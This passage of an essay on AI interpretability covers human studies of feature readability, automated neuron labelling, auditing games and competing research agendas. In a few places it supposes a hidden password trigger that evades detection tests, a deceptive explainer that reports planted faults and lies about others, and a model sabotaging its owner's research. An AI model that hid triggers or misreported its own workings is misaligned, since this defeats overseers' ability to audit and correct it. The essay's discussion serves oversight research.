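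Many important decisions lack even this kind of check. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a judge who keeps someone in jail never learns whether they would have committed a crime if released. People may also disagree about the right answer, such as how long a fair sentence should be. Most of the high-stakes decisions Rudin writes about have at least one of these problems. A true explanation would be most valuable for these decisions, but the people making them get little of the feedback they need to learn which explanations to trust.

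A model's research plan falls between these cases. Someone can check its arithmetic, confirm that the papers it cites exist and calculate whether the experiment has enough participants. But whether the question deserves a year of work is a matter of judgement, and the plan could pass all of those checks even if the model chose the question for a bad reason.

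## Will explanation catch up with capability?

Current methods can't give a true account of why a model proposed a particular research plan. The methods will improve, but a method that works on the models of 2026 may fail on later, stronger models if those are harder to interpret.

### Do models become clearer as they improve?

Stronger models might instead be easier to read, at least for a while. In 2019, Hubinger described a conjecture by Chris Olah that readability would fall, rise and then fall again as models improved. A simple model, such as a linear one, is easy to read. A somewhat stronger network is confusing because it lacks the capacity to represent clear concepts, so it uses muddled ones that only roughly match anything in the world. A stronger network still can represent clear concepts, many of which people recognise. Olah thought this improvement would continue up to roughly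 human ability. Beyond that, models would become harder to read because their concepts, though still clear, would be alien to people.

Olah based the rising part of the curve on image classifiers, having found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Hubinger suspected that the final fall would happen only if people had to interpret the models without AI assistance.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) later tested how well people could predict what activates individual units in nine image models, the oldest of which was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. They showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that hardly activated it, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time,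 compared with 50% for guessing. People did no better on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, although the largest model had 13 times as many parameters and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

This counts against the conjecture, but *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the test. The researchers repeated it for two of the models, replacing the strongly activating examples with images that revealed almost nothing about the unit. People should have had to guess, but they were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because they could often rule out the wrong image. In the original experiment, they were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. The useful examples therefore raised accuracy by 23 points for ResNet-50 and more than 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses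 the order of the two models.

Colin and colleagues designed a test without this shortcut. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in six models and showed people where each feature was active in nine images. Some participants then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in words, and the researchers measured how similar their descriptions were.

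| Model | Training data | Click score (chance = 50) | Similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled images | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 |

The last four are general-purpose models about the size of ViT-B, and people found all of them harder to interpret. A model's performance on other tasks didn't predict its scores. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real connection.

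Two other properties did predict the scores: whether a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the image, and whether the model sorted things into broad categories as people do. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2. This suggests that developers could make strong image models more readable by training them differently.

Some evidence supports Olah. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that among convolutional networks, the family that includes InceptionV1, smaller and less accurate models are usually harder to interpret. But vision transformers, the newer design that all six of Colin and colleagues' models use, also tended to score low on interpretability.

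An average for a whole model can also hide a split within it. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. These neurons probably represent something in the data, since two models are unlikely to develop the same muddle by chance. In language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of shared neurons R grew with the total number of neurons N roughly as

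R = c × N^α,

with α between 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by 60%.

The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, one of them responded to JavaScript so consistently that the researchers used it to pick JavaScript out of a mixed collection of code with almost no mistakes. The other neurons still responded to a mix of inputs.

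Dravid and colleagues explain this split with a budget. They assume that a network represents more features than it has neurons, and that the importance of the r-th feature is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. The network chooses how cleanly to isolate each feature, sᵣ, to maximise

Σ r^(−β) × log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a muddled feature clearer is worth more than further improving a clear one. In the best solution, the number of features with a neuron of their own grows as N^(1/β), so α = 0.6 corresponds to β of about 1.7. A larger network gives more features their own neurons, but it also has more minor features to pack together in the rest.

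Olah may therefore be right that concepts become clearer, even if a complete explanation becomes harder. The researchers didn't trace circuits, so it is unclear how much the shared neurons contribute to a model's output. Training can also affect the trend. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that Guide Labs' measures of readability improved with scale in models trained with a concept layer.

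These studies don't test Olah's prediction about models beyond human ability. There is a hint from chess, where the deeper layers of a strong network matched human concepts less well than its early layers did. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is also less informative than its predecessor's, but the model's internal concepts could still be clear.

### Can capable models do the explaining?

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, people couldn't label billions of them by hand. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, a much older and weaker model (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*).

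GPT-4 was given passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short label for the neuron, such as "references to movies, characters and entertainment". It then predicted the neuron's activations on text from the label alone. According to The Decoder, the label's score depended on how well these predictions matched the real activations. This is forward simulation with a model in place of a person. It measures how well the label predicts activations, so no one has to judge whether the label sounds right.

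OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. GPT-4 wrote better labels than weaker models did, but worse ones than people. Asking it to think of counterexamples and revise its labels helped. The method worked less well on larger models, according to The Decoder, so explainers may have to improve quickly just to keep up with the models they explain. GPT-4 was also far stronger than GPT-2, whereas a company that wants to explain its best model has no stronger model to use.

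Many researchers now use a simpler test called detection, in which a model reads a feature's label and predicts whether a given text activates that feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes simulation and detection as the two dominant approaches. Korznikov and colleagues used detection to test their sparse model's neurons.

A set of well-labelled features can still leave out much of what a model does. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that among small sparse autoencoders, those with more clearly defined features tended to capture less of the model's activity (a rank correlation of −0.66). An autoencoder chosen for its clear labels could therefore miss more of that activity.

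Detection tests can also overlook rare behaviour. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 texts, of which 990 are recipes and ten contain a password that makes the model misbehave. An explainer labels the feature "recipes", and researchers check the label on 50 of these texts chosen at random. The chance that none of the 50 contains the password is about

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

If one of them does, the label is still right for 49 of the 50 texts. A better test would search for texts that the label fails to predict, but the explainer would need some way to find them.

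By 2026, models could explain some weights as well as label neurons. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's explainer wrote rules for individual weights, though most weights had no reliable rule. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a paper in which GPT-6 Astra interpreted and modified a model's raw weights, written out as text. He got one of the paper's examples to work with Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough to run on his laptop.

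Reading weights directly could avoid the errors of a readable substitute, but large models have far too many weights to read in full. At five characters per weight, a billion weights would be as long as about 1,700 copies of *War and Peace*. The explainer would have to choose which parts to read, and it could miss the cause of a behaviour just as a person could.

The harder problem is checking an explanation when nobody understands the explainer. One way is to test the explainer on a model with a known fault, which Olah's team at OpenAI called an "auditing game". One researcher altered an image classifier, for instance to label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another had to identify the change with interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes a later version at Anthropic, in which one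 team deliberately introduced a fault into a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Researchers could give automated explainers the same test and count the faults they find, but the test would cover only faults that someone had thought to plant. An explainer that found 95 out of 100 might still miss most of the faults that arise naturally in training. A high score would be even less reassuring if the explainer might be deceptive, because it could report the planted faults correctly and lie about others.

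A safer approach is to ask the explainer for predictions that people can test. Gao and colleagues' explanation of bracket counting predicted that a model would fail on long nested lists, and anyone could confirm this by running the model. That test would work even if an untrustworthy AI had written the explanation. But a few runs can't confirm that a model would never sabotage its owner's research, so people would have to trust either the explainer or a long chain of reasoning they might not be able to follow.

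### What researchers are betting on

Researchers disagree about how much they need to explain. In 2025, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set the company the goal of reaching a point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He compares this to giving the model a medical scan, which would reveal, for example, a tendency to lie or seek power. Such a scan wouldn't require a complete explanation of the model.

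Amodei's best argument is how quickly the field has moved recently. Within about a year, researchers had learned to trace a language model's steps in some cases and had identified millions of concepts inside models. Still, Anthropic had found only 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. His forecast was also more cautious than the company's goal. He was willing to bet strongly on a reliable scan arriving between 2030 and 2035.

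The 2027 goal looks unlikely to be met on time. Anthropic's later methods can often identify the unstated step in answering a short factual question, but to find most problems in a model, researchers would need to know how often their tools miss faults and raise false alarms. The experiments on Claude described earlier don't measure either rate for faults in general.

After disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to more limited, practical aims. It now prefers to choose a specific safety problem and use whatever method solves it best, even a very simple one. This makes progress easy to measure, and a probe that catches harmful requests is useful even if nobody knows how the model would have answered them. But the probe only flags these requests, so a good score on such a task is not evidence that the model has become more explainable.

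Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks trying to reverse-engineer neural networks is misguided. He argues that their behaviour emerges from too many interacting parts to reduce to a mechanism a person can follow, and that years of work have produced little of practical value. He would rather start with broad patterns in a model's activity, such as those associated with honesty, and learn to monitor and control them. Scientists study many complex systems this way, as when weather forecasters use pressure and temperature without following individual molecules.

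Those who still want complete understanding can reply that networks may be more like software than weather. Olah compared his aim to recovering a program's source code from the finished program. Hubinger writes that Olah expected the result to be enormous, perhaps as large as the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), but faithful and understandable. People could look up the part they needed without reading it all.

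The comparison with software works only if a network has parts that someone can understand separately. Gao and colleagues found such parts in language models trained with few connections, but ARC's researchers can't fully explain most of their own tiny networks. Sheng and Fu's circuits for single rules didn't explain how a model combined those rules. The dispute remains open, and Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations with different aims and assumptions.

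The AI-safety company Conjecture proposed to avoid the problem by building systems from understandable parts. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes systems that would reason in ways people recognise, so that a chess program would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Engineers could still use neural networks for some parts, but they would track every part they didn't understand, which the company called "Magic", and use as few of these as possible.

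The best argument for this plan is that people have a lot of experience with human abilities and failures. If a system stayed within the human range, its owners could predict its limits and manage it in the ways they already manage people's work. The plan aimed for limited systems that a careful user could control, without anyone first having to work out how to give a superhuman AI good values.

Conjecture admitted that the plan would be a slower way to reach advanced AI. It compared the plan to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which needed a lot of specialised human work and was much weaker than AlphaZero. The comparison is also a good argument against the plan, because it suggests that understandable parts may be unable to compete with a large network that learns for itself.

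Critics also asked what would keep such a system safe. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, expected that someone could make it superhuman by changing a few settings, and agreed that the safety argument would then fail. Conjecture planned to keep the system secure, but people outside the company would have to trust its word that the system was safe, as they do with a black box. Competitors might also copy the design without its limits.

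The 2023 proposal withheld most technical details and reported no test results, so it doesn't show how useful such a system could be. How explainable it would be depends largely on which parts still contain Magic. If 19 parts of a system were readable but the twentieth, a large language model, made all the difficult decisions, people could follow information through the system and still not know why it chose one plan over another. The most useful models of late 2026 are still large networks that learn most of their methods in training.

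### Who would pay for a readable model?

A readable model can be worth buying even if it is somewhat weaker. Models A and B from the first section succeed on 90% and 85% of tasks, so B fails on 5,000 more of every 100,000 tasks. If each failure costs $20 to fix, B's extra failures cost $100,000. But if B's explanations help people catch 200 mistakes that would have cost $1,000 each, they save $200,000. The savings might be larger for a hospital and zero for a company that translates menus.

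Amodei expects explanation to become a commercial advantage in industries where customers need reasons for decisions. He notes that banks and operators of safety-critical equipment avoid AI in some applications because they can't set limits on its mistakes. He adds that the law requires explanations in mortgage lending that opaque models can't provide. Where opaque models aren't allowed, a readable model only has to do better than the older method.

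This argument is weaker for language models than it seems. Credit decisions are often based on tables of facts about borrowers, and on the FICO data Rudin's readable model did at least as well as the black boxes. A lender can already meet many of its legal duties with a model like that, so it has little legal reason to pay for a readable language model unless the decision also depends on documents or conversations.

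The legal standard for an explanation also differs from the one used here. American law entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act covers certain high-risk systems, including many used for credit and hiring. It provides a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. A bank might satisfy this by telling an applicant that it used an AI risk score and that low income was the main reason for the refusal. It wouldn't necessarily have to show how the model calculated the score, or give enough detail for the applicant to predict how a higher income would affect the result.

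Buyers may also struggle to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, people were most confident when describing features of DINOv2, even though that model had the lowest click score and their descriptions of its features agreed least. A company that attaches persuasive reasons to an ordinary model could therefore undercut one that has spent more to make its model readable. Independent forward-simulation tests would let buyers compare the two models and give developers a reason to compete on explanations that help people predict what a model will do.
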